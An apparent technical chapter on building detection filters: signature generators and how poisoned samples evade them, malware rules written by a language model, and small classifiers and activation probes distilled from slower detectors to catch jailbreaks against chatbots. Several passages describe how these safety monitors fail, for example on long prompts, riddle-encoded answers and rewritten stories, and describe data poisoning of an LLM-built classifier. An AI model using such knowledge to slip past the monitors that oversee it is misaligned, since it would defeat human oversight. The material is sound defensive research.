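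When an attack is recognisable by something missing, the attacker can evade the filter without influencing the collection. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (2007), studied malicious images that exploited an old software flaw by leaving out a required colour table. Polygraph and a newer system, Hamsa, built signatures only from strings that were present, so their signatures could not represent the missing table. Hamsa and Polygraph's two pattern-based signature types each had a median miss rate of 100%, and the best single Bayes signature still missed 63% of attacks.

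The harmless traffic made matters worse because it predated the attacks. The dates and times in the malicious traffic therefore looked distinctive, and the systems copied them into the signatures. Some of these signatures could work for at most ten minutes, and others for at most one. Old traffic is less likely to contain the new attack, but an engineer who uses it should remove fields such as dates before looking for patterns.

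The problem also affects filters built with LLMs. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a classifier built from flagged chatbot requests. The classifier then flagged up to 100% of harmless requests of the kinds they had targeted.

### Noise-tolerant generators and human confirmation

*Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) describes a signature generator designed to tolerate harmless items among the suspicious ones. It builds a signature one string at a time. At each step, it considers only strings that keep the signature's matches in harmless traffic within a set limit, and picks the one that keeps the largest number of suspicious items matched. The limit tightens as the signature grows. In the paper's example, the first string may appear in at most 20% of harmless traffic and the first two together in at most 8%, and the limits for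 three, four and five strings are 4%, 2% and 1%.

This design comes with a guarantee. Let a be the share of the suspicious collection that consists of real attacks, and let L be the sum of the limits, here 0.35. The share of those attacks that the signature misses is at most:

L × (1 − a) / a

If 5% of the collection is harmless, the signature misses at most 1.84% of the attacks. At 10% the bound is 3.89%, and at 20% it is 8.75%. If half the collection is harmless, the bound rises to 35%, which is too weak to be much use. Hamsa did better in tests on artificial worms, where its signatures missed no attacks even when 70% of the collection was harmless.

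The guarantee holds only if the harmless items in the suspicious collection resemble normal traffic, and Perdisci and colleagues designed their decoys not to. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left it open. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that the guarantee also covers only attacks already in the collection. When they added irrelevant features to 100 attacks, Hamsa's signature missed 5% of later attacks, compared with 70% for Polygraph's. Hamsa also assumes that each attack contains strings that are unusual in harmless traffic, but the images with the missing colour table contained none.

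An attacker might also try to plant items in the benign collection so that a good signature appears to cause false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest collecting harmless traffic at random times over a longer period, which makes it harder for the attacker to know when to send such items.

A human reviewer can keep decoys out of the collection by checking cases before they are added, because the reviewer can see that a decoy does no harm. To save time, the reviewer can check a few cases from each group. An automated screen takes less human effort but is less reliable. When Huang and colleagues used a second model to inspect incoming cases, it missed 10.3% of the polluted ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

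The reviewer has to confirm which feature makes each flagged case an attack, as well as confirming the label. Checking the label alone doesn't solve the problem that Newsome and colleagues described, because every one of those cases really is an attack. For worms, they recommended running the vulnerable program under observation to see which parts of the attack take control of it. For the mailbox emails, the reviewer can delete the odd footer and check whether the message would still trick someone into giving up a password. It would, so the footer should stay out of the rule even though all 340 copies contain it.

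## Writing signatures and rules from flagged cases

The engineer can compare a collection of confirmed attacks with a collection of harmless items to look for something that the attacks share and the harmless items lack. An algorithm can do this by comparing the attacks as strings of bytes, or a language model can turn its reasons for a verdict into rules. The algorithms came first, and they still work well when an attack has to contain particular bytes.

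### Finding shared strings by algorithm

*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) automated the simplest version of this for network worms. It cuts suspicious traffic into blocks, counts how many suspicious connections contain each block, and proposes the most common blocks as signatures, so each signature is a single unbroken string. The content determines where a block ends, so if a worm's author inserts an extra byte, only the nearby blocks change, whereas with fixed-length blocks every later block would shift.

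A single-string signature fails against a *polymorphic* worm, which re-encodes itself each time it spreads. Its copies may share only fragments of a few bytes, which are short enough to occur in harmless traffic too. But a worm also has to exploit a flaw in the software it attacks. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) examined more than fifteen such flaws and found that nearly all of them could be exploited only if some bytes stayed fixed. For one flaw in the Apache web server, the request must contain `GET`, `HTTP/1.1`, the header name `Host:` twice, and part of a memory address that diverts the server to the worm's code. Ordinary web requests also contain most of these strings, so Polygraph requires them in combination.

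The same method works on text. Here are three shortened wordings of the mailbox email:

```
your mailbox is full: x41.test/login within 24 hours to keep access
mailbox closing, see k9.example/login within one day or lose access
we will delete this mailbox. z7.invalid/login restores it within 3 days. keep access
```

The software first lists every string that meets a minimum length and occurs in enough of the samples, then drops any that occur only inside a longer one. If it looks for strings of at least five characters that all three emails share, it finds four: `mailbox`, `/login`, `within` and `access`. None is suspicious alone. Polygraph can combine them in three ways.

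A *conjunction* signature matches any email that contains all four strings, in any order. Suppose `mailbox` appears in 1% of harmless emails, `/login` in 4%, `within` in 10% and `access` in 8%. If the strings occurred independently, the share of harmless emails with all four would be:

0.01 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0000032

That is about three emails in a million. But genuine password notices use these words together, so the true rate could easily be a hundred times higher. The engineer has to count the matches in the benign collection instead of relying on multiplication.

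An *ordered sequence* also requires the strings to appear in the same order as in the samples. The regex would be `mailbox.*/login.*within.*access`, where `.*` matches any text. It can't match more harmless emails than the conjunction does, and usually matches fewer, but it would miss an email that put the deadline before the link.

A *Bayes* signature gives each string a score and flags an email when the total passes a threshold. If t is the share of suspicious samples that contain the string and s is the share of harmless ones, then:

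score = log(t / s)

| String | Share of harmless emails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `mailbox` | 1% | 4.6 |
| `/login` | 4% | 3.2 |
| `within` | 10% | 2.3 |
| `access` | 8% | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 10, the signature still flags an email that lacks `within` or `access`, but not one that lacks `mailbox` or `/login`. Polygraph automatically sets the threshold to the value that catches the most suspicious samples while keeping false alarms on harmless traffic below a chosen limit.

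For ordered sequences, the software also has to avoid patterns made of scattered characters. The strings `oxnxexzxtwox` and `ytwoyoynyeyz` share the letters o, n, e and z in that order, as well as the unbroken string `two`. The pattern `o.*n.*e.*z` has more letters but is nearly useless, because it would match about 55% of random 1,000-byte strings, compared with 0.00006% for `two`. Polygraph therefore adds one point for each matching character and subtracts 0.8 for each gap between them. The scattered pattern scores 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6, and `two` scores 3.

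Newsome and colleagues tested the signatures for the Apache flaw on 125,301 web requests recorded at a research laboratory:

| Signature | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Longest shared string (`HTTP/1.1`) | 92.5% |
| Best single string (two bytes of the memory address) | 0.008%, about 10 requests |
| Bayes | 0.008%, about 10 requests |
| Conjunction | 0.0024%, about 3 requests |
| Ordered sequence | 0.0008%, about 1 request |

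None of the signatures missed any of the test worms, even though the researchers had filled every changeable byte with random values. The Bayes signature did no better than the best single string because the other strings were so common in web requests that they added almost nothing to the score.

Polygraph needed at least three samples of a worm. With only two, its signatures included strings that the samples shared by coincidence, and those signatures missed every later copy of the worm. For conjunctions and ordered sequences, Polygraph can also separate different attacks automatically. It starts with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature raises the fewest false alarms, stopping when any further merge would raise too many.

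Some malware signatures are still conjunctions. *AutoPYara* (2026) describes a signature generator and gives an example rule that requires a file to contain all five of its byte strings. These strings were chosen because almost all of the 613 files in a group contained them.

The worm studies showed that polluted samples can mislead these algorithms, but the algorithms are limited even when the samples are clean. A worm has to exploit a particular flaw, whereas a malicious program that the victim starts can, in principle, change all of its bytes and still do the same thing. Emails can be reworded just as freely. The reworded message "Please confirm your mailbox by tomorrow evening" contains neither `within` nor `access`, so it evades the conjunction and the ordered sequence. Even if its link still ends in `/login`, it scores only 7.8 and evades the Bayes signature too.

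### Turning a model's reasons into rules

A language model can describe what an attack does, and a rule based on that description need not depend on any particular bytes. Gemini wrote rules of this kind for Trident, the malware detector built by Saul and colleagues. The rules are in jq, a language for searching structured data. Before Gemini read the sandbox reports, the researchers removed fields such as other tools' verdicts, leaving only each program's behaviour.

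Of the 13,998 rules that Gemini wrote from 4,307 reports, the researchers kept the 8,648 that passed five checks:

1. It has valid syntax.
2. It matches the sample it came from.
3. It matches none of the 7,006 harmless files in the first month's data.
4. It causes errors on fewer than 10% of that month's files.
5. It finishes running within five minutes.

The proxy-settings rule described earlier failed the third check, with 158 matches. When Gemini analyzed a single report, it had no count of how many harmless programs also changed those settings. Writing this criterion as a rule let the researchers measure how often the rule would be wrong.

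A program that matches several rules is more likely to be malware than one that matches a single rule, but only if the rules describe different behaviours. Ten rules that all detect a program adding itself to the startup list provide little more evidence than one. Trident therefore counts how many clusters of similar rules contain at least one match. Let k be that number and τ a threshold:

- k = 0: the file passes as harmless
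- k between 1 and τ: Gemini reads the report and decides
- k greater than τ: the file counts as malware

With τ = 0, the system never calls Gemini. The researchers chose τ = 6 for their main tests because, in a validation month, nearly all the harmless files that matched any rules matched six clusters or fewer. Most false alarms therefore went to Gemini, which could correct them. Many of the rules within a cluster were redundant. When the researchers kept one random rule from each cluster, recall in the validation month was still about 93%.

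The full system adds a *static classifier*, a small model that examines a file without running it, using features such as the file's size, its byte frequencies and the system functions it refers to. The classifier, the rules and Gemini each get one vote, and the majority decides. Trident queries Gemini only when the classifier and the rules disagree. If the rules are inconclusive and the classifier and Gemini disagree, Trident labels the file malware only if the classifier's score is high enough. The threshold is 0.99 if Gemini labels the file harmless and 0.5 if Gemini labels it malicious. Such ties accounted for 1.2% of decisions.

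| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if one file in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 96.2% | 8.8% | 1% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 6% |
| Rules, with Gemini for uncertain files | 93.6% | 0.24% | 28% |
| Static classifier alone | 93.6% | 0.10% | 48% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 76% |

The Gemini figures come from a random sample of 1,000 files and the others are averages over later months, so small differences between them may be due to chance. The last column applies the precision formula to the measured rates.

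Compared with Gemini alone, the rules lost about two percentage points of recall but removed about four fifths of the false alarms. Using Gemini for the uncertain files then removed about 85% of the remaining false alarms and lowered recall by 0.6 points. This second step also illustrates the earlier warning about cascades, because the harmless files that matched rules were also harder for the model. If nearly all of them went to Gemini, it wrongly flagged about 15% of them, compared with 8.8% of harmless files in general.

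### How the rules aged

Saul and colleagues used files from September 2019 or earlier to write the rules and train the static classifier, then left both unchanged for the following twelve months. The rules could call Gemini for uncertain files. The next table shows the share of malware that the rules and the classifier each missed, separately for families in the original data and new ones.

| Month | Malware from new families | Missed by rules with Gemini (known / new) | Missed by static classifier (known / new) |
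|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 5.4% / 24.1% | 3.6% / 50.3% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 6.1% / 14.1% | 3.8% / 34.4% |
| May 2020 | 12.7% | 4.7% / 11.7% | 3.4% / 11.1% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 6.9% / 5.2% | 11.1% / 7.5% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 3.4% / 16.8% | 15.3% / 27.0% |

In October 2019 the static classifier was slightly better overall, missing 5.2% of malware against 6.1% for the rules. By September 2020 the classifier missed 17.1%, while the rules missed 5.4%. New malware families explain only part of the change, because the classifier's miss rate on known families, which made up most of the malware, also rose from 3.6% to 15.3%. New files from those known families looked different from earlier ones but behaved in much the same way.

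A new malware family, fynloski, appeared in January 2020. The static classifier gave a fynloski sample a score of 0.36, far below the 0.983 threshold for a malware verdict. Several rules matched the sample because it shared behaviours with three older families. An attacker can change a file's size or byte frequencies by adding code that does nothing, but needs a different technique to avoid a rule that describes how the malware hides its files.

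Behavioural data doesn't fully explain why the rules lasted. The researchers also trained Neurlux, an existing neural network design for malware detection, on the same kind of sandbox reports, and it performed slightly better than the rules for the first six months but worse for the last six. Saul and colleagues suspect that Gemini's general knowledge kept it from relying on coincidences. They cite earlier research in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of samples in one dataset, all of them malware. A classifier trained on that data could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, whereas an LLM is likely to recognise it as the name of a music service. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

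Gemini's training data might also have included the 2019 and 2020 malware. To check, the researchers collected nearly 5,000 samples, spread evenly across 520 families and first seen in 2026, more than a year after the model's January 2025 knowledge cutoff. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write new rules from 4,307 of them and tested those rules on the other 589. The rules alone reached 93.9% recall, almost the same as the 94.2% on the older data.

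This is good evidence that memorisation did not produce the earlier result, but less evidence about ageing, because all the samples came from the same year. The researchers had no new harmless files and filtered the rules on the old ones, so the false positive rate on 2026 software is unknown.

### What the rules could not express

Most of the malware that the rules missed had sparse sandbox reports, and in every sandbox the typical report for a missed sample was much shorter than for a detected one. Some samples had crashed early, and malware can also detect a sandbox and do nothing harmful while inside it. Better rules wouldn't help with these files, because the evidence is missing from the report. Adding the static classifier raised recall because it doesn't need the program to run.

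The rule language lost other information. Malware often gives its files random names, and a model can usually tell that `qjfkhj` is a random string while `olepro` is not. In jq, however, Gemini could only approximate randomness with a regex such as:

`[a-z]{5,10}\.(exe|dll)`

A rule that matches any name of five to ten lower-case letters followed by `.exe` or `.dll` also matches `notepad.exe`. Saul and colleagues found several rules of this kind among the causes of false alarms. They suggest passing the matches to a small program that tests whether a name is random. An engineer can often keep more of the model's reasoning by having the rule call a function when a pattern can't express the idea.

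### Checking rules before anyone uses them

Three other systems use a language model to write rules, but they start from different evidence and check the results differently. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes RuleLLM, which starts from malicious Python packages. *LLMDYara* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a conference talk by engineers at Alibaba Cloud, starts from malware program files. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) starts from recordings of the network traffic that malware produces in a sandbox.

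| System | Input | What a rule must pass | Harmless items used while building rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident | Sandbox reports | Five checks, no repair | 7,006 files |
| RuleLLM | Package code and descriptions | Compilation, with up to five repairs | None |
| LLMDYara | Strings and functions from program files | Filtering of features before the model selects them | A database with billions of entries |
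| RuleAutoPilot | Network recordings | Syntax, a match on the source, silence on harmless traffic, with up to three repairs | Part of a set of 981 recordings |

RuleLLM groups similar pieces of code from 1,633 malicious packages and gives GPT-4o several pieces at a time, so that a rule doesn't depend on the details of one package. GPT-4o drafts rules, reviews them against its own analysis and merges those that overlap. An agent then compiles each rule and uses any error messages to repair it. This produced 763 rules, 452 in YARA and 311 in Semgrep, which matches the structure of program code.

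The compile-and-repair step raised recall from 56.8% with GPT-4o alone to 84.3%, and precision from 62.9% to 79.2%. The complete system reached 91.8% recall and 85.2% precision. When Zhang and colleagues wrote YARA rules from only two packages in each group, the rules detected 90.3% of the remaining packages.

But the 85.2% precision depends on a test set with 1,633 malicious packages and only 500 legitimate ones. At 91.8% recall, the rules caught about 1,499 malicious packages, so that precision implies about 260 false alarms, or 52% of the legitimate packages. At these rates, if one package in 1,000 were malicious, only about 0.2% of the flags would be right. The legitimate packages were popular ones and about seven times as long as the malicious ones, which gave the rules more code to match by accident. Checking that a rule compiles can't reveal this problem, since even a rule that matches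 every package will compile.

It also can't reveal a rule that matches nothing. Of the 763 rules, 127 matched no malicious packages, though Trident's second check would have rejected any that failed on their own source. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) reports a similar problem with rules for searching security logs, where several of the models tested wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic.

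Wang and colleagues' LLMDYara extracts strings and functions from malware files and, to reduce false alarms, removes those that also occur in a very large database of harmless software. A fine-tuned model then selects the most useful strings and picks out short pieces of code, such as the few instructions that decrypt hidden data. In the rule, wildcards replace memory offsets and some constants in that code, since these can differ between variants. If encryption hides the strings and the functions are unreadable, the system uses a file fingerprint called DNAHash instead.

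The team wrote rules from 17,435 samples in 151 malware families, then tested them on 58,156 other samples and 2.3 million harmless files. Testing on that many harmless files matters when a system produces thousands of rules. Trident's 8,648 rules together flagged 1.6% of harmless files in later months. If no two rules had flagged the same file, the average rule would have flagged about two harmless files in a million. Trident's researchers had 7,006 harmless files, but they would have needed about 1.5 million without a match to be reasonably sure that a rule stays below that rate.

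RuleAutoPilot gives the clearest evidence of what each check contributes. It first removes network connections that also occur when harmless programs run, such as update checks and time synchronisation. This step removed 88.8% of the background connections in 1,296 malware recordings, along with 2.0% of the relevant ones. A model then writes rules for Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic, and the system replays the recordings to test what the rules match. When a rule fails, the system sends the model the error, or the traffic that the rule wrongly matched or missed.

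Rehman and colleagues scored the rules by how well their alerts agreed with those of expert-written rules on the same traffic. The score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. They then added the checks one at a time:

| Checks in use | F1 | Harmless recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Valid syntax | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Also matches the source recording | 0.537 | 0.128% |
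| Also silent on harmless recordings | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Replaying the malware traffic brought most of the improvement in detection. It also slightly increased false alarms, probably because repairing a rule that never matches often means loosening it. Replaying harmless traffic then cut false alarms by about 95% without reducing F1. Most rules needed no repair, and about half of the 247 attempted repairs succeeded.

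The 0.006% rate must be an average over many small sets of rules, one set for each malware recording, because a single match among 981 harmless recordings would be 0.1%. A company that installed all the rules together would see a higher rate.

The checks around the model mattered about as much as the choice of model. On a subset of 200 recordings, RuleAutoPilot reached an F1 of 0.524 with the open model gpt-oss-120b, while two general coding agents using the same model reached 0.416 and 0.400. With the stronger Claude Opus 5, RuleAutoPilot reached 0.656 and the coding agent Claude Code reached 0.623. Claude Code had higher recall, but its rules flagged eleven times as many connections as the expert rules, while RuleAutoPilot's flagged 1.5 times as many.

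Rehman and colleagues also tried a program that used no model and wrote a rule for every domain name, web address and similar detail it found. Its recall was 81%, but its precision was only 13%. Finding details that a rule could match is therefore easy, and the model mainly helps by choosing among them.

Agreement with expert rules is an imperfect measure, because a good rule that relies on different evidence counts as a mistake. Bertiger and colleagues also judged their email rules against human-written ones. The choice of standard matters again when the engineer tests a finished filter.

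### Behaviour, surface strings and delay

RuleLLM generates YARA rules, which usually look for a specific string, and Semgrep rules, which can match the structure of code. A Semgrep rule can match a function call whatever the variables are named, so renaming them doesn't evade it. About 80% of the YARA rules each detected fewer than ten malicious packages, compared with about 40% of the Semgrep rules. But broader rules can also match benign code, and nearly 40 of the Semgrep rules had a precision close to zero.

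Network rules often depend on names that an attacker can replace. On other recordings from the same malware family, RuleAutoPilot's rules reached an F1 of 0.67, not far below the expert rules' 0.75. On other families, they reached 0.06 and the expert rules 0.16. Trident's rules, by contrast, caught most malware from new families, though the measures differ. The gap shows that a domain name used by one family is little help in detecting another, while families often share ways of hiding files or surviving a restart. It doesn't mean that the network rules were badly written, since such rules often aim to identify one family.

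Encryption makes network rules even more dependent on names. RuleAutoPilot's F1 fell from 0.614 on mostly unencrypted recordings to 0.355 on mostly encrypted ones. Of the 89 rules it wrote for 40 fully encrypted recordings, 26 matched the server name sent at the start of the connection and 38 matched the name the computer looked up beforehand. If those names were encrypted too, the rules would have to rely on the timing and number of connections. RuleAutoPilot already handled such evidence poorly, and its failures to write any rule were concentrated in recordings where the evidence was spread over many connections.

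Behavioural rules for malware have a different drawback, the wait for the sandbox. Trident needs a sandbox report for every file, even those its static classifier could classify correctly without one. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. Running each for five minutes would occupy about 15,600 sandboxes around the clock, not counting harmless files. Few users would wait five minutes to open an attachment. Saul and colleagues expect that a company would use faster methods for the easy files and send only the rest through the sandbox.

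The delay is much smaller when the item itself contains the behaviour. For the mailbox email, the engineer could take the behavioural rule from earlier and add an exception for approved suppliers:

```
sender's name mentions the IT department
and the link leads outside the company's domains
and the link does not lead to an approved supplier
```

The mail server can check all three conditions as soon as the message arrives. The last condition lets through genuine IT notices that link to an outside service, as long as someone keeps the supplier list up to date.

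Adding a condition that the linked page prompts for a password would reduce false alarms. But the server would then have to open the page and wait for it to load, and the attacker could show the server a harmless page, much as malware behaves harmlessly in a sandbox. The condition is more useful as a second check on messages the quick rule has already held back.

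## Training a small classifier on the model's verdicts

A rule works only if someone can write down what to look for. When attackers can phrase the same request in thousands of ways, an engineer can instead train a small classifier to reproduce the slow detector's verdicts. Engineers call this *distillation*, and they call the slow detector the *teacher* and the small classifier the *student*. For the mail provider, the work would go like this:

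1. The teacher judges a large sample of past emails. At the earlier price of $0.001 per email, a million verdicts cost $1,000, a tenth of the cost of judging one day's mail.
2. The engineer sets some of the emails aside and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its parameters until its scores are close to the teacher's verdicts.
3. The engineer chooses a threshold using the emails set aside. To limit false alarms to 0.1%, the engineer could score 100,000 harmless emails and put the threshold where only 100 of them exceed it.
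4. The student runs on all mail, without the teacher.

The threshold has to be set on separate data because a student usually fits its training emails better than new ones. The choice of threshold also depends on which mistakes matter most. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for Google's chatbot filters, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less heavily than a missed attack, because they considered it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally.

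The training sample should include emails that the teacher cleared. In the payroll example, the teacher wrongly flagged 20 of 400 emails from an outside firm, and a rule written from those 20 blocked all 400. A student trained on all 400 verdicts would get 380 harmless labels and 20 harmful ones. If nothing in the emails distinguished the two groups, the student would estimate a 5% chance of phishing for each email and let them all through. Training can average out random mistakes in this way, but not consistent ones.

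### Hard and soft labels

The teacher can supply a *hard label*, which is either harmful (1) or harmless (0), or a *soft label*, which is its estimated probability that the item is harmful. Training minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as the student's scores move away from the labels. If p is the student's score and q is the teacher's probability, the usual losses for one item are:

- hard label: −log(p) if the label is harmful, −log(1 − p) if it is harmless
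- soft label: −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here are both losses for three emails, with the teacher's probability rounded to 0 or 1 for the hard label. The last two columns show the label minus the student's score. Training changes the student's raw score (before conversion to a probability) in proportion to this difference, raising it if the difference is positive and lowering it if negative.

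| Email | Teacher (q) | Student (p) | Hard loss | Soft loss | Correction, hard | Correction, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox warning | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.29 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Payroll notice | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.87 | +0.70 | +0.30 |
| Newsletter | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | 0.44 | | |

The payroll notice is harmless, but the teacher scored it 0.60, slightly in favor of flagging it. Rounding that score up to 1 discards the uncertainty, so the hard label pushes the student towards the wrong answer more than twice as strongly as the soft label does. The average hard and soft losses are not comparable, because the soft loss stays above zero even when the student matches the teacher exactly. For the payroll notice, the minimum soft loss is 0.67.

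Soft labels don't always help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for Anthropic's chatbot Claude on soft labels from a larger classifier, but hard labels worked about as well. Those hard labels came from the process that generated the training conversations, so they may have had fewer errors than labels made by rounding a teacher's scores.

### What the student never receives

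For the mailbox email, the student receives the text and the number 0.95, but not the teacher's reason, which is that the sender poses as the IT department while the link leads elsewhere. The student has to learn from many examples which features matter, and it may rely on the phrase "24 hours" if that phrase is common enough in the phishing emails.

The student's input also lacks the results of the teacher's tools. Suppose the teacher opens each link in a sandbox, and two emails have identical wording, but one links to a fake login page and the other to a real supplier's site. A student that reads only the wording receives the same input twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 0, and it minimizes its loss by scoring both emails 0.5. More training examples wouldn't help, because the wording doesn't show where the links lead.

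The same problem arises when a classifier reads only part of a conversation. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read Claude's answer without the prompt. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the user asks a riddle in which "sun's fire" means hydrogen and "sea's gift" means salt. The answer explains how to make hydrochloric acid, but without the riddle it reads like poetry.

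An *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt, replaced this pair. Testers trying to get dangerous information out of Claude had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system, and found 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the improvement could be partly luck. Because of the extra context it reads, the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

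### Reading a large model's activations

An activation probe recovers some of the missing context with little extra compute, because the deployed model has already processed the conversation and its activations for one token can reflect everything before it. The probe still lacks the teacher's reasoning, but it starts from features that a large model has computed.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

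Besides adding computation, a probe can delay responses, because users may have to wait for each token's score. Alfano and colleagues measured this delay with 64 simultaneous users on a model running on four graphics processors. When the probe shared one of those processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, output fell by 0.6%.

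*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The researchers used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. Claude models had generated the prompts to fit a written policy, so the researchers didn't need a slow detector to label them.

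| Method | Illustrative extra compute | Comparable separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to one costing 25% |

The percentages are shares of the protected model's compute. Anthropic kept the model's exact design confidential, so the percentages for the probes and the retrained layer are rough illustrations. The third method appends a question about whether the prompt is harmful and reads the activations at the end of that question. The fourth retrains a copy of the model's final layer to answer "harmful" or "not".

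The retrained layer and some separate classifiers performed equally well on the test set, which included unfamiliar attacks, but the retrained layer did worse on data resembling its training prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's features, which seem to generalise better. An engineer who compared students only on data like the training set might therefore choose the wrong one. None of the test attacks targeted these detectors directly, so the ranking might change against attackers who target them.

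### Finding harm in a long input

The probe that averages all tokens did badly because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. The moving-average probe updates a running score after each token:

new average = 0.5 × token's score + 0.5 × previous average

It then uses the highest value the average reaches. Ten harmful tokens in a row bring the average from 0 to 0.999. But a single token with a mistaken score of 1 brings it to 0.5, and two in a row bring it to 0.75. A long harmless prompt has many places where such mistakes can happen.

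Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their labels came from cybersecurity experts and synthetic conversations rather than an LLM's verdicts, but probes trained on such verdicts would face the same difficulty. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. For the long-prompt tests, they surrounded requests with code from software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

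| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
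| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights have to add up to 1, so the harmless tokens in a very long prompt can together take most of the weight. A MultiMax probe avoids this by using only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned features. A rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the influence of a single stray token, and a harmful passage keeps its high score however long the rest of the prompt is.

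Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out.

The rolling attention probe's overall weighted error was 2.6%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.0%. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. But the probe missed only 2.4% of published *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8.7% for Flash. It also flagged about half as many harmless cybersecurity questions as Flash did.

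The probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting values did. For typical starting values, the weighted error was 6.4% with the simplest design and 2.5% with the best. Picking the best of 100 sets of starting values usually reduced the error by only about 0.3 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. The search closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance, and found designs similar to MultiMax.

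A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it has a related training problem. The label describes the whole conversation, but the probe has to score each token. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the score for their shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead gave each token's loss a weight based on its raw score z:

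weight of token t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

For three tokens with raw scores of −3, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The formula therefore barely penalises the probe for giving the opening of a harmful conversation a low score, but heavily penalises the false alarm on the third token if the conversation is harmless. The researchers also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token was less likely to cause a flag. The probe performed best with both changes.

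### Probes in a cascade

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which an LLM judged only the prompts that their probe scored between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. The share of cost can differ from the share of prompts because long prompts cost much more to judge than short ones. The error bars were wide enough that the improvement over Flash may not be real, but the saving is large either way.

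Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a similar small gain in 2025, probably because the two stages made different mistakes. Their best cascades cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The researchers warned that the gain might disappear if attackers found the first stage easier to fool.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* combines the probe's score with the score from a second stage. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too. The final raw score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In tests on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, a probe combined with a separate classifier worked better than two separate classifiers combined, because their errors overlapped less.

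Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, recording what it would have blocked. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the company's first published version. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23% for the first version.

Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier cascade without a probe had five in 569,000, which is equivalent to one or two in 198,000. The result therefore doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system harder to beat, but it suggests that an eightfold saving over the earlier cascade came without a large loss of protection.

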